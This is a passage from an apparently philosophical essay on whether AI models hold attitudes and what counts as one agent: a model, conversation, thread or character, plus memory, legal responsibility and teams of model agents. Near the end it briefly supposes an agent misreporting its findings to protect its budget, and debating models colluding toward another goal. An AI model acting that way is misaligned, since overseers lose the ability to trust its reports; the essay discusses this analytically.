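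A conversation may still be too large a unit to count as one mind. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe a new being, which he calls "Aura", has emerged from their chats. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a conversation in which a model drifted from its usual assistant character to one like Aura. One could say that a second mind replaced the first, or that Aura is the same mind in every conversation where that character appears.

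Beckmann and Butlin offer some evidence that a character such as Aura depends on the model's internal states as well as on the transcript. In a small experiment, they altered the states that a model had stored while writing its earlier replies as Aura, but left the text unchanged. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. But the new character also inherits everything stored under the old one, which makes the change look more like one mind altering its personality, and Beckmann and Butlin leave the question open.

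### A model with lasting memory

The views that tie agents to conversations are simplest when every conversation starts afresh, and many no longer do. Willison (2025) reports that in April 2025 ChatGPT became able to refer to all of a user's past chats. *ContextFact* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that stores each fact with its context, such as the reasons for it, and links facts about the same person or project across conversations.

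Suppose that on Monday a user and a chatbot plan a holiday by train because the user hates flying. On Tuesday the user starts a new conversation, and the software gives the model a note saying that she prefers trains. Is she talking to the same agent?

Chalmers's definition does not settle this, because Tuesday's conversation includes a note rather than Monday's full history. If the note counts as memory, all her conversations may belong to one thread, which divides whenever she opens two conversations at once. If it doesn't, a thread may also end within a single long conversation, when the software replaces the early part with a summary. A defender of threads could say that continuity comes in degrees, as it does for people, who forget most of what they hear.

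Goldstein's view adapts more easily, since he says that conversations only roughly separate one agent from another. If we can best predict Monday's and Tuesday's behaviour by ascribing one set of beliefs and desires, there is one agent. But shared information is not enough. A travel agent who reads a colleague's notes on a client will also suggest trains, but we do not conclude that the two are one person. For the chatbot to be one agent on both days, its own goals and decisions would probably have to carry over too, but present memory systems mostly store facts about the user.

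A model that kept and followed a record of its own decisions would be more like a company, whose plans can outlast the directors who made them. The table applies each view to a change of model and to a new conversation. The last column is an inference from the views, and none of these philosophers states it in this form.

| What has the attitudes | A different model takes over mid-conversation | A new conversation begins, with notes from the last |
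|---|---|---|
| The model | A new holder | The same holder |
| A virtual instance | A new holder | A new holder, who has the notes |
| A thread | The same holder | Unclear; it depends on whether notes count as memory |
| The agent that best predicts the behaviour | The same holder, if its beliefs and goals stay much the same | The same holder, if its goals carry over as well as facts |
| A character, wherever it appears in one model | A new holder | The same holder, if the character returns |

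Groups can also be hard to tell apart, as in the example of the two committees with the same five members. Registration mostly solves this problem for companies, but a registration number would not solve it for a chatbot unless people first agreed on what the number identified.

### Who pays

Unlike a language model, a company owns assets, so a court can fine it or order it to pay compensation. People who object to what a language model has done make their claims against its developer or whoever deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a customer about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

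Tollefsen infers that companies literally have intentions partly from the practice of holding them responsible. This argument doesn't extend to language models, because there is no established practice of holding them responsible in their own right.

But the absence of such a practice is weak evidence that models lack attitudes, because a new law could create one without changing any model. List cites a 2017 European Parliament report which suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. List himself proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Assets or insurance could then pay for any harm.

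List wants to avoid responsibility gaps, such as the one left when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry blamed carelessness throughout the company, but no individual was held responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. A similar gap could arise with an AI system even if everyone who built and ran it had been careful. List accepts that filling the gap is not enough reason to blame a machine, since nobody blames a hurricane. To be responsible, an agent must be able to make moral judgments and act on them, and must have enough information and control over its choices.

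Even if a model met these conditions, a fine would affect it differently from a company. A fine can change a company's conduct because shareholders lose money and managers fear for their jobs. A model could pay through an insurance policy, but it would have no members who minded the loss. The fine would probably work through the developer, who could retrain or withdraw the model.

### Teams of agents

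Developers increasingly have several model agents work on a task together. If each agent has attitudes, or at least quasi-attitudes, then the team, unlike a single model, has parts that have them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) includes the distinction between individual and collective agency as one of its dimensions, and draws on List's work.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a mathematical test close to interpretivism. A group counts as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. This simplified description must also predict the effects of interventions, such as changing what the members want.

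Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a learning system with two parts. A "critic" learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" chooses the action that the critic rates most highly. The critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor at high ratings, and neither aims at the reward itself. But the two together behave like a single agent that maximises reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is valid in a simple case.

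They also exclude cases like Dennett's lectern. Anything counts as rational if we suppose it is indifferent between all outcomes, so they call something a non-trivial agent only if it changes how it acts in response to changes elsewhere. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members never adapt in this way.

To test the idea on voting, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries who decide how much to pollute. They treated each country as one agent with the utility

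U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D are numbers that describe what the country cares about. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels. For comparison, they also measured the error from assuming that nothing would change.

Treating countries as agents reduced the prediction error by 95% under a voting rule that uses payments to encourage honest votes, and by about 89% when each country adopted its median vote. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9% worse than assuming no change. So a group can fail the test even if every member is perfectly rational, and the result depends heavily on how the members reach decisions.

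Passing the test does not show that a group's attitudes are irreducible. Under the payment rule, a country's utility is the sum of its citizens' utilities, so a reductionist can explain why the prediction works. The simulated citizens also had simple preferences and were not language models. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their test to debates in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, since these debates could fail if the models worked together towards some other goal.

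Which arguments about groups apply to a team of language models depends on whether attitudes belong to the model or to each conversation. If five agents run on the same model and attitudes belong to the model, the team has only one holder of attitudes and is not a group of agents. If attitudes belong to conversations, there are five holders. The summative account can then be applied, because the team has several members with attitudes, and the agents' majority judgments can be inconsistent in the same way as the three directors'. Such inconsistency may not matter much when the five agents have the same information, because they may usually agree. But developers often give each agent a different part of the task, and then the team could reach a conclusion that every agent would reject, like the company that built a plant its researchers and engineers all expected to lose money.

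Moen's objection applies again if the agents have different goals. An agent with instructions to protect its own budget might misreport its findings, and we would have to look at the individual agents to understand the team's decision. The target challenge also applies again if one agent directs the others, because anyone who predicts the team may really be interpreting the agent in charge.

The argument from parsimony also applies to teams of model agents, but less strongly. Rupert prefers to explain a company through its staff partly because we have independent evidence that people have minds. We have no comparable evidence about model agents, whose attitudes are as disputed as the team's. If treating five agents as one predicts their behaviour better than treating them separately, an interpretivist has no obvious reason to ascribe beliefs to each agent but not to the team.
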